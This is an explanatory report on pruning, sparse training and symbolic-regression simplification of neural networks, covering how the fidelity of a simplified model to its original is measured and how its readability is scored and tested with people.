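# The trade-off between transparency and accuracy when neural networks are pruned or rewritten as formulas

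## What it means to simplify a trained network

Simplifying a trained neural network means deriving from it a second model that a person can read more easily. The second model may have fewer connections, internal signals that each stand for a recognisable concept, or short formulas in place of learned parts. People simplify networks because a network of any useful size stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numbers, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about how it will behave. But the simplified model may not compute the same thing as the original. Researchers therefore study the trade-off between how closely it matches the original and how easy it is to read, and what a reader can conclude from it about the original network.

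This report defines the following terms because the literature uses them loosely. The original model is the trained network before simplification, and the simplified model is the version derived from it. Accuracy is how often, or how closely, a model's outputs match the true answers. Fidelity is how closely the simplified model's outputs match the original model's, right or wrong, on a stated set of inputs. Transparency is how well a person can follow the computation by reading the model. Auditability is whether a checker can establish facts about a model's behaviour by examining it or a simplified version of it. A simplified model can be very readable and still be unsuitable for an audit, for instance when its outputs differ from the original's on exactly the inputs that worry the checker.

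### Weights, neurons and layers

Mathematically, a neural network is a function. Numbers go in (the brightness of pixels, or codes for words), numbers come out (a score for each possible answer), and a long chain of simple arithmetic lies between. The unit of that arithmetic is the neuron, which multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curved function *f*:

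*o*ⱼ = *f* ( Σᵢ *w*ⱼᵢ *o*ᵢ )

Here *o*ᵢ is the output, or activation, of neuron *i*, and *w*ⱼᵢ is the weight on the connection from *i* to *j*. Neurons form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to reduce the network's error on examples, so nobody chooses them by hand. Because *f* is nonlinear, the effect of a weight depends on what the rest of the network is doing at that moment. If *f* were linear, a reader could multiply all the layers out into a single table of weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that the same weight can also take part in many different computations and contribute differently to each, which makes it harder to interpret.

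Large language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes everything that follows as a series of additions to that vector. The running total, called the residual stream, equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Layers use it to pass results to later layers, and it does no processing itself.

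Two kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much weight to give that token and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each token separately. It consists of ordinary neurons, with one set of weights leading into a wide layer and another leading back out. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, alternates the two over 96 layers.

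Before each component receives the vector, LayerNorm (layer normalization) subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues leave LayerNorm out of their analysis because it can be merged into the neighbouring weights, up to a variable scaling. That scaling makes a network harder to simplify. The divisor depends on the whole vector, so removing one component changes the scale at which later components receive everything else. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses RMSNorm, a variant that doesn't subtract the mean, so that a zero in the stream keeps its special meaning.

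### Four kinds of simplification

Pruning a trained network means setting some of its weights to zero, or removing whole neurons or attention heads, where the loss of accuracy seems tolerable. The result is a smaller network of the same type.

Training with sparse weights keeps a network simple from the start. After every training step, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI keep only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

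In replacement by sparse features, an auxiliary network learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, corresponds to one concept. The layer's computation can then use those features.

To convert part of a trained network into a formula, researchers record the component's inputs and outputs and search for a short mathematical expression that reproduces the relation between them. This search is called symbolic regression, and a network in which a formula has replaced a learned component is called a hybrid model. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) provides software that does this for components of many kinds of network. The formula is usually approximate, but it can be exact when the component is designed to be small. For example, *Weights to Code* (2026) describes a transformer whose MLP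 parts take so few inputs that the search finds expressions such as 2*u*₁ + *u*₂.

Unlike the other three, sparse training needs no original model, because the sparse network is trained from scratch. Fidelity therefore matters only when someone links the sparse network to an existing dense one, meaning one with nearly all its weights in use. Gao and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments with "bridges", learned translations between the activations of the two networks.

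### Circuits and ablation

A whole network is often too much to explain, so researchers look for a circuit, a small set of the network's nodes and connections said to carry out one task. To test a circuit, they switch off, or ablate, everything outside it and check whether the model can still do the task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines this formally. The whole model *M* defines a function *M*(*x*) from inputs to output scores, and each circuit *C* defines a function *C*(*x*), which is what the model computes on *x* when every node outside *C* is ablated.

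Turning a component off means setting its activation to a particular value, and there are several ways to choose that value. Zero ablation uses zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. If a component's output is normally around 5, for example, 0 is not a neutral value. Mean ablation uses the component's average over some reference inputs, which removes only the information that varies among them. Wang and colleagues used it to study how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes sentences like "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to". They averaged over sentences with the same template but three different names, so the ablated components kept the grammar but lost the information that one name occurs twice, which the task depends on.

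Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with the one it had on a different input, and optimal ablation replaces it with the constant that least harms the model's performance. Resampling can miss components that carry relevant information shared by the two inputs. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the model must recall whether a variable holds a set or a string. The paired prompts use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them leaves the name intact and doesn't reveal the part of the circuit that copies it.

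Whether a circuit appears to do a task can depend on what replaces the rest of the network, so a claim that it does the task is incomplete without the replacement rule. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits kept an accuracy of 0.14 to 0.68 under mean ablation on the kind of input they were found on, while the larger models failed almost completely under zero ablation. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) therefore evaluates a circuit only together with a stated replacement rule.

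### A worked example: the sine function

Suppose a component of a network takes one number *x* and has learned to output sin *x* for inputs between −1 and 1. Someone records its outputs on that range and considers replacing the component with either *x* or *x* − *x*³/6. A common measure of a formula's complexity, used by SymTorch's search program, is the number of variables, constants and operations in the formula when it is written as a tree. By this measure, *x* has a complexity of 1 and *x* − *x*³/6 has a complexity of 7.

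| Formula | Complexity | Largest error from −1 to 1 | Error at *x* = 3 | Error at *x* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 | 0.159 | 2.86 | 4.76 |
| *x* − *x*³/6 | 7 | 0.008 | 1.64 | 5.91 |

Within the recorded range, the longer formula uses six more symbols than *x* and cuts the worst error by a factor of about twenty. Neither formula is both simpler and more accurate than the other, so both belong to the Pareto front, the set of candidates that cannot be made simpler without more error or more accurate without more complexity. Which one is good enough depends on the inputs. If the component only receives values between −0.5 and 0.5, the formula *x* is never off by more than 0.021, so the longer formula reduces the error very little.

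Both formulas fail outside the range, and nothing in the recorded data indicates that they will. The sine always stays between −1 and 1, but at *x* = 3 the short formula gives 3 and the long one gives −1.5. A close fit inside the range doesn't prevent this. The long formula was twenty times more accurate there, but by *x* = 4 it is less accurate than the short one.

These errors measure distance from the true sine. They also measure fidelity to the component only if it keeps following the sine beyond 1, which training on −1 to 1 does not ensure. If its output instead levels off at 0.84, the value of sin 1, for all larger inputs, then at *x* = 3 the formula *x* misses the component by 2.16 and *x* − *x*³/6 misses it by 2.34. The longer formula is the worse match for the component there, even though it is closer to the true sine. Which formula is the better simplification depends on whether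 the goal is to approximate the sine or to reproduce the component.

### Skeletonization and rule extraction

Researchers pruned networks to understand them long before transformers. In the late 1980s Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, complained that the inside of a network looked like "a big pile of goo" and proposed trimming it to the units that matter. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without it minus the error with it. Computing this directly takes a full pass through the training examples for every unit, so they estimated it by attaching a multiplier to each unit's output, 1 for present and 0 for absent, and calculating how fast the error changes as the multiplier moves away from 1. The procedure trains the network, removes the least relevant unit, and repeats. On a puzzle with seven input features, of which two suffice, it found a sufficient pair in all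 100 runs; random removal would succeed 9.5% of the time. Mozer and Smolensky wanted to improve learning, but also to describe networks by a few rules. For the second purpose, they wrote, one may prefer a simple network that is right on 95% of cases to a complex one that is right on all of them. In one example, a network has four on-off inputs, A to D, and its output should be on when A and B are both on, or when all four are off. After training, one hidden unit handled the rule (A and B on) and one handled the exception (all four off). Removing the less relevant unit would leave a network that can be described by a single rule and is right on 15 of the 16 possible inputs.

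A parallel line of work, rule extraction, translated trained networks into if-then rules or decision trees, which are flowcharts of tests on the input. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) gave the field its standard criteria for a set of rules, which are accuracy, fidelity, consistency (whether rules extracted after different training sessions classify new examples alike) and comprehensibility, measured in practice by the number and length of the rules. The best-known method of the period is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It grows a decision tree, and at each branch it can generate new inputs and have the network classify them, so it does not run out of examples. It extends the tree wherever the likely gain in fidelity is greatest and keeps the result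 readable by stopping at a size limit, which was 15 tests in the experiments. On four real datasets, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. They were 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points less accurate than the networks, but more accurate than trees that a standard algorithm learned directly from the data. On one dataset, for recognizing promoters in DNA, the tree matched the true answer more often (87.6%) than it matched the network (85.7%).

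### Replacing the original or explaining it

A result like the one on promoters can count as a success or a defect, depending on why the rules were extracted. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argued that the field had confused two goals. Rule extraction *using* neural networks aims for an accurate, comprehensible model and treats the network only as a means to it. Fidelity to the network is then irrelevant, since the rules don't need to reproduce its mistakes. Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to understand the trained network itself. Accuracy doesn't matter for this goal, and Zhou considers rules that outperform the network undesirable because they do not reveal how it works.

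A simplified model of any kind may replace the original, or it may only explain an original that stays in use. Tan and colleagues do both. They replaced between one and seven MLP layers of a language model with formulas. This made the model 2% to 19% faster but somewhat reduced the quality of its predictions. In another experiment, they trained a small network on a single simulated path of the Lorenz system, a textbook case of chaotic motion, and then substituted formulas for its MLP. The original network did best on the path it had trained on, but the version with formulas had a substantially lower error over 200 new paths from random starting points. They suggest that the MLP had overfitted, picking up piecemeal shortcuts that do not carry over to new paths. The formulas are an improvement for predicting the Lorenz system, but they leave out the shortcuts that someone studying the network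 would want to find.

What a checker can learn from the simplified model also depends on which of the two uses it serves. If it replaces the original, the checker is reading the system that runs, although only the converted parts of a hybrid model are readable. Differences from the retired network don't mislead the checker about the new one. If the original stays in use, the checker can read the simplified model correctly and still be wrong about the original wherever the two behave differently. In Mozer and Smolensky's small network, for example, the trimmed version's output is off when all four inputs are off, but the original's output is on.

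## Measuring how closely the simplified model follows the original

Fidelity is a comparison of two functions. To put a number on it, someone must choose how to score the difference on a single input and how to combine the scores over many inputs. Let *M* be the original model, *S* the simplified model, and *d* a scoring rule that gives zero when their outputs are the same. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines the two usual ways to combine the scores:

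average error = the expected value of *d*(*M*(*x*), *S*(*x*)) when *x* comes from a distribution *D*

worst-case error = the largest value of *d*(*M*(*x*), *S*(*x*)) over all possible inputs *x*

The distribution *D* specifies which inputs occur and how often. In practice a test set stands in for it.

### Average and worst-case error

A limit on the worst-case error also limits the average error, whatever *D* is, because an average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it. But the average error can be very small even when the worst-case error is arbitrarily large. Suppose *S* matches *M* on every input except one, which *D* produces once in a million draws. If the outputs on that input differ by 1,000, the average error is only 0.001. If the input were rarer and the difference proportionally larger, the average would be the same. An input that *D* never produces doesn't affect the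 average at all.

A small average error limits how often large errors occur. If the average error is 0.01, an error of 1 or more can occur on at most 1% of draws from *D*. This helps a user who cares about typical inputs, but not someone checking for rare bad behaviour.

Testing can't establish the worst case either, unless it covers every input. If the simplified model agrees with the original on a thousand random inputs, it could still disagree on up to about 0.3% of inputs, at 95% confidence. For the formula *x* in the sine example, calculus gives both the average and the worst error. Between −1 and 1, the average is 0.040, about a quarter of the worst. Nobody can do this calculation for a large language model, so the measures below are nearly always averages over a test set. They are most informative on inputs that weren't used to build the simplified model, a distinction that *Evaluating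 Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) also makes for explanations of networks. Even then, they apply only to inputs of the kind tested.

### Numerical outputs

When the output is a number, the usual measures are the mean squared error and R²:

MSE = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*M*(*x*ᵢ) − *S*(*x*ᵢ))²

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (*M*(*x*ᵢ) − *S*(*x*ᵢ))² / Σᵢ (*M*(*x*ᵢ) − *m*)²

Here *m* is the average of the original model's outputs. Because the errors are squared, one error of 10 adds as much to the MSE as a hundred errors of 1, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the MSE alone. The MSE also depends on the units of the output, so an MSE of 0.004 may be small or large. R² has no units. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a simplified model that does no better than always predicting *m*.

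R² depends heavily on the choice of inputs, because it divides the error by how much the original's outputs vary over them. If the original is the sine and the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, the formula *x* has an R² of 0.987. If they are spread evenly from −3 to 3, its R² is −1.77, which is worse than always predicting zero. Both measures assess accuracy instead if the true answers replace *M*(*x*ᵢ), so a reader of a reported R² needs to know which target the calculation used.

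### Predictions and Cohen's kappa

For classifiers, the simplest measure of fidelity is prediction agreement, the share of inputs on which *M* and *S* choose the same answer. Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still disagree on many inputs. For example, two classifiers that choose between two possible answers might each be right on 900 of 1,000 inputs. If they make the same 100 mistakes, they agree on every input. If they have no mistakes in common, they disagree on 200 inputs, because exactly one of them is wrong on each.

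Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) prove the general version in *The Illusion of Equivalency*. If both models have accuracy α, the share of inputs that both get right can be anywhere from 2α − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to α. At 60% accuracy, it can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. They call this share correctness agreement and propose it as a measure. Subtracting it from 1 does not give the share of changed answers, because the remainder includes inputs that both models get wrong. They interpret a value of 0.682 for one compressed model as a flip rate of 31.8%. Given the reported accuracies of 80.8% before compression and 71.0% after, only 15.4% of the questions went from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

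Raw agreement can be high for an uninteresting reason when one answer is rare. Suppose the original flags 2% of inputs as dangerous and the simplified model never flags anything. They agree on 98% of inputs, although the simplified model has lost the very behaviour a checker would ask about. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

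*P*ₒ is the observed agreement. *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if each model kept its own frequency of each answer but gave its answers independently of the other. In the example, *P*ₑ = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98, so κ is 0. If the simplified model also flags 2% of inputs, and the original flags half of those, agreement is still 98%, but *P*ₑ falls to 0.9608 and κ rises to 0.49.

Kappa depends only on the chosen answers, so it is the same whether a model assigns its choice a probability of 51% or 99%. It also varies with how common each answer is, which makes values from different test sets hard to compare.

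### Probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and two models can choose the same token with very different probabilities for the rest. Three measures compare the whole distributions. If *P* is the original's distribution and *Q* the simplified model's, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σᵥ *P*(*v*) log (*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*))

where the sum runs over all tokens *v*. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each distribution with their average, *A* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

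JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *A*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *A*)

Total variation adds up the differences in probability and halves the sum:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σᵥ |*P*(*v*) − *Q*(*v*)|

Total variation (TV) is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) prefer TV and Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) to Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) because both are symmetric and lie between 0 and 1 (for JS, with base-2 logarithms). KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) has no upper limit, and tokens to which *Q* gives almost no probability can dominate it.

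The table compares three simplified models with an original that gives three possible tokens the probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05.

| Simplified model's probabilities | Same top token? | TV | JS (base 2) | KL (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | no | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | yes | 0.40 | 0.175 | 0.695 |
| 0.525, 0.475, one in a million | yes | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.492 |

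The only model that changes the top token has the smallest KL and JS divergences. The model in the last row shifts just as little probability, but its KL divergence is about ninety times larger because it gives almost no probability to a token that has a 5% probability in the original model.

Divergence on a single token is a poor guide to whether the answer changes, but over many tokens the relation is much tighter for total variation. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) compared 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 language models with their originals and counted how often the top token changed. The share of changed tokens was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. No theorem guarantees this, but Almeida Felicio proves that the top token can change only if the total variation is at least half the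 gap between the original's two highest probabilities. The resulting upper limit on the share of changed tokens is loose, and a typical copy reached 16% of it.

KL is harder to convert into a number of changed tokens. A small disturbance of size ε shifts the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to ε, but KL grows with ε². The number of changed tokens therefore grows roughly with the square root of KL, and dividing KL by four only halves it. The conversion also depends on the text, because KL is averaged over tokens. In worked solutions to school mathematics problems, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, so a given average KL corresponds to fewer changed tokens than in ordinary prose. When Almeida Felicio compared copies of different models on different texts, the copy with the lower KL had more changed tokens in 10.8% of pairs, compared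 with 1.3% for total variation. When the copies came from the same model and were compared on the same text, KL almost always ranked them correctly.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text. It equals exp(−(1/*N*) Σₜ log *q*ₜ), where *q*ₜ is the probability the model gave the *t*-th token and *N* is the number of tokens. This compares a model with the text, not with another model, so the change in perplexity after compression is not a measure of fidelity, though many papers report it as one. Gains on some tokens can cancel losses on others. If the original gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and the simplified model gives them 0.1 and 0.4, both have a perplexity of 5. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) point out in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that adding symmetric noise of any size to the log-probabilities leaves perplexity unchanged on average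 but makes the generated text worse.

### Unchanged accuracy, changed answers

The best evidence on how far accuracy and fidelity diverge comes from quantization, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits. Quantization doesn't make a network easier to read, but like pruning, it produces a smaller model that people expect to behave like the original. Researchers have compared many quantized models with their originals answer by answer.

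Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers "flipped" from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the figures on multiple-choice tests by another 20% to 40%. Flips also rose steadily as the researchers pruned more weights with Wanda, a common pruning method, or pruned more of the last layers, while accuracy barely changed.

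Dutta and colleagues traced the balance between gains and losses to the margin between a model's two most probable options. Compression acts like noise, so it mostly changes answers with a small margin, and those are more often wrong to begin with. In a 4-bit copy of Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, 5.0% of the originally right answers changed on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 13.2% of the originally wrong ones. Because each question has four options, a wrong answer that changes has at least a one-in-three chance of becoming right, and the gains and losses nearly cancel. The changed answers were also a sign of differences in open-ended conversation, where GPT-4, used as a judge, scored most of the compressed versions of the larger models below the originals.

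In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) looked for the same effect in public evaluation records covering 1,707 pairs of a compressed model and a task. The median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, but the median share of questions that flipped was 12.0%. In 145 pairs, accuracy was exactly the same after compression, yet in half of those at least 7.2% of questions had flipped. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. The records cover only models that people chose to submit or release, so they don't show what compression does on average, but they do show that an unchanged score is weak evidence that a compressed model closely follows the original.

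Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent. If that margin is *m* and a share *p* of questions flip, a standard equivalence test needs about 6.18 × *p*/*m*² questions for an 80% chance of confirming that two equally accurate models are within the margin. At MMLU's typical flip rate of 14% and a margin of two percentage points, that is 2,164 questions. Passing the test is evidence only that the models' accuracies are within the margin, and the compressed model may still flip 14% of the answers.

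Pruned models diverge in the same way. In *As easy as PIE* (2025), Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues trained 30 pruned and 30 unpruned versions of BERT, an early transformer, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then compared the majority answer of each group. With the pruning method that generally preserved the most accuracy, the groups disagreed on 3% of test inputs when 20% of the weights were removed, 5% when 50% were removed and 13% when 90% were removed. Accuracy fell much further on the disputed inputs than overall, and other researchers have found that the damage is concentrated on certain classes. The study compared groups of separately trained networks, so it shows the effect of pruning in general, not how faithfully one pruned network follows its own original.

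Simplification does not cause every flip, or changed answer. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compared 8-bit copies of three small models with their 16-bit originals on 307,900 decisions. Accuracy changed by at most 0.018 percentage points and about 99% of answers stayed the same, but around a thousand decisions went from right to wrong and a similar number went from wrong to right. In a smaller check on the largest of the three, running the 16-bit model on different software changed as many answers (0.83%) as reducing its precision did. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) therefore measures a noise floor, the flips that occur without compression, and cites work that attributes only the flips above that floor to compression.

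Compression can change many of a model's answers while barely affecting its accuracy. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), an 8-bit copy of the small model Qwen3-0.6B differed from the 16-bit original on 5.0% of answers, partly because of rounding noise. A copy with about 6 bits per weight differed from the 8-bit copy on 15.8% of answers, although its accuracy, 49.8%, was slightly above the original's 49.6%. Accuracy fell sharply only at 4 bits, to 36.8%, where half the answers changed.

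Counting flips can also miss changes caused by compression. Qamar and colleagues found two small models that answered "true" to every question in a reading test, both before and after compression, so the flip rate was zero and accuracy stayed at 62.2%, the share of questions whose correct answer is "true". In a larger model, compression to 4 bits lowered accuracy on a physical-reasoning test from 68.9% to 68.7% and flipped 4.84% of answers. But the total variation at the end of the prompt was 0.56, which means that more than half of the probability had moved, mostly without changing which option the model chose.

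Equal fidelity also doesn't imply equal accuracy. Almeida Felicio pruned two copies of the same Gemma model by different methods until both had the same KL divergence from the original on mathematics problems and nearly the same share of changed tokens. One method lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while the other raised it by 4.8. Two copies can change the same share of tokens without changing the same ones, and a few tokens can determine whether a solution is right.

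### Matched fidelity

Fidelity also matters when researchers compare the sizes of two simplified models. Any circuit can be made smaller by letting it follow its network less closely, so if one network's circuit has fewer nodes than another's, the network may be simpler, or the circuit may be a worse copy. A fair comparison requires circuits with equal fidelity.

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) compares circuits from image classifiers before and after pruning at equal fidelity. For each class, such as American alligator, an optimization procedure finds a circuit that, under mean ablation, reproduces the network's decisions on whether an image belongs to the class. Zhang measures fidelity with kappa rather than raw agreement because heavily pruned networks rarely predict some classes, and a circuit that never predicted them would still agree with the network on most images. Zhang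 takes the lowest kappa among the compared networks' circuits as the target and trims every other circuit until it just meets that target. For alligators, the unpruned network's circuit began with 16.7% of the nodes and a kappa of 0.72, while the least faithful circuit, from a network with 90% of its weights removed, had a kappa of 0.68. Trimming reduced the unpruned network's circuit to 15.8% of the nodes, so a comparison without this step would have overstated that network's complexity.

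The circuits must also have the right target. Zhang trains each one to reproduce its network's decisions, including the mistakes, because training on the correct labels rewards a circuit for fixing the network's errors and may produce rules that the network doesn't use. Gao and colleagues instead compare circuits at equal task loss, which ensures that the circuits perform equally well but doesn't measure how closely they follow their networks.

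LayerNorm's scaling can also distort the match. Ablating most nodes shrinks the divisor, which amplifies the remaining nodes and can let them compensate for the missing ones. Zhang prevents this by keeping the divisor at or above its value in the full network. Removing this limit lowered the average kappa from 0.78 to 0.63 for the unpruned network's circuits, but only from 0.74 to about 0.70 for those of the most heavily pruned networks, so the pruned circuits looked smaller than they should. Even with the limit, the common level of agreement is modest, at an average kappa of 0.69, and two circuits that reach it may disagree with their networks on quite different images.

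## Measuring how readable the simplified model is

A simplified model's size is only a rough guide to how easy it is to read, because transparency also depends on the reader and on what the reader wants to find out. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses a common division of transparency into three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can inspect all of it at once and work out its output for a given input. It is decomposable if each part, such as a weight, makes sense on its own. It is algorithmically transparent if the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. A linear formula with 500 terms is decomposable, since each coefficient has a plain meaning, but nobody could simulate it in their head. Taken literally, the third property holds for any network with published weights, so it does little to guarantee that a model is readable.

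A network can be auditable even if nobody can follow its weights. Mozer and Smolensky's small network has four on-off inputs, so a checker can settle any question about its outputs by running it on all 16 combinations. The trimmed version is easy to read, but it isn't a reliable guide to the original.

### Counting weights, nodes and symbols

Testing readability takes time and requires human readers, so researchers usually count parts of the model instead. Each of the common counts can fall without the model becoming easier to read.

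Pruning always lowers the number of nonzero weights, but this may not make a network easier to interpret. In Zhang's image classifiers, the circuits in the pruned networks had about 3 to 9 times fewer weights than those in the unpruned network. However, they had no fewer nodes at equal fidelity, and a reader has to interpret the nodes. *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) found almost no correlation (0.092) between the share of weights removed and an automated interpretability score.

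Circuit size is usually a count of nodes or edges. Gao and colleagues use the average number of edges over 20 small programming tasks as their main measure of interpretability, though they call circuit size only a proxy. The count depends on what qualifies as a node. Their nodes are very small, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head, while other researchers use whole attention heads, which gives fewer but much more complicated parts. Merging nodes that seem to do the same job also lowers the count, but Gao and colleagues warn that this can hide superposition, in which the same units represent several concepts.

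Two of their circuits, from different networks, show that the count can mislead. One decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark and has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The other decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two and, after some manual merging, has 7 nodes and 4 edges. The bracket circuit is smaller by either count, but its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, compared with 41 for the components of the quotation circuit, and the description omits further units with another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand the quotation circuit without data from the task, but expect this to be difficult for the bracket circuit. Interpreting each circuit took them about a day, although they had picked ones that looked simple.

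The usual measure of a formula's readability is the number of nodes in its expression tree, which *GESR* (2026) uses. *GENSR* (2026) counts tokens and equates a lower count with a more human-readable formula. In *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data* (2012), participants rated how hard 25 expressions were to interpret. Size affected the ratings, but expressions of the same size received different ones. Nesting made expressions harder to interpret, while a small number of compact blocks made them easier. For example, sin(cos √*x*) has four nodes and 2*x* + 3*y* + 5*z* has eleven, but it is much easier to see how the longer formula responds to a change in *x*. Symbolic fidelity, the share of a KAN's edge functions that a short formula matches, has a similar limitation, because it doesn't measure how readable the combined formula is.

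Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of an explanation's simplicity, which may rank explanations differently. Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation. It is hard to apply because it is often unclear what counts as one entity, and a very complex entity counts the same as a simple one. Conciseness is the length of the description in bits, given some background knowledge. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. Compressing a file of weights shortens its description but makes the file unreadable. Similarly, if *F* stands for a formula with forty symbols, *F*(*x*) + 1 is short, but the reader still has to look up *F*. A short program can print a million digits of π, but nobody can find the 500,000th digit by reading the code.

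### A readability score for formulas

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, derived a score from people's answers instead of choosing a count in advance. Their online survey drew 334 responses, each with eight multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. Half of the questions tested simulatability, for instance by asking for the approximate output of a formula at given inputs. The other half tested decomposability, for instance by asking whether the output stays bounded as one variable changes. Respondents also rated their confidence. Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by the average confidence and fitted a linear formula to the result, as a percentage:

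readability = 79.1 − 0.2*ℓ* − 0.5*o* − 3.4*f* − 4.5*c*

Here *ℓ* is the number of nodes, *o* the number of operations, *f* the number of non-arithmetic operations such as sine or square root, and *c* the number of times one non-arithmetic operation is applied directly to another. Each non-arithmetic operation lowers the score by 3.4 points, as much as 17 extra nodes. The score is 57.6 for sin(cos √*x*) and 74.4 for 2*x* + 3*y* + 5*z*, so the second formula is rated more readable even though it has more nodes.

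The score and the node count can disagree even about two ways of writing the same function. The expressions sin *x* · cos *x* and sin(2*x*)/2 are equal for every *x*:

| Measure | sin *x* · cos *x* | sin(2*x*)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the expression tree | 5 | 6 |
| Operations | 3 | 3 |
| Non-arithmetic operations | 2 | 1 |
| Characters when typed as sin(x)*cos(x) or sin(2*x)/2 | 13 | 10 |
| Readability score (higher is better) | 69.8 | 73.0 |

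A search that minimizes nodes would keep the first form, while one that minimizes typed characters would keep the second. The two forms have the same outputs, so they are equally faithful to the network. Which is better depends on the reader's question. The second makes it easy to see that the output stays between −½ and ½, while the first shows that it is zero wherever the sine or cosine is zero.

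The score is rough. After merging similar formulas, Virgolin and colleagues had only 73 data points, and the fit had an R² of about 0.5 and a mean error of 26%. A gap of 3.2 points is therefore weak evidence that people would find the second form easier. But the choice of measure affects which formulas a search finds. On two datasets about heating and cooling buildings, a search that minimized length found formulas that were about half as long as those from a search guided by the score but had about twice the readability penalty. Virgolin and colleagues judged these formulas by inspection and did not run a second survey on them.

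### Tests with people

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the largest test of whether readable models help people. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the main experiments, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences between the groups came from how the model was presented.

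In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. Those who saw the coefficients of the eight-feature model did worst, even worse than people who saw no coefficients. Neither group followed the model more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have improved their estimates.

Seeing the coefficients also made people worse at catching a serious mistake. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom, so they greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the coefficients corrected this price less than people who did not. The effect appeared again in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices, but not in a third with 1,000 people, who estimated every price before they saw the model. In a fourth, with 800 people, it appeared unless a message pointed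 out the apartment's unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked how odd the apartment was because the coefficients overloaded them with information.

The researchers had used the same coefficients to identify the apartment that the model would misprice. Searching a readable model for failures is a different task from using it case by case, and the experiments didn't test it. They tested only how laypeople use linear models of apartment prices case by case.

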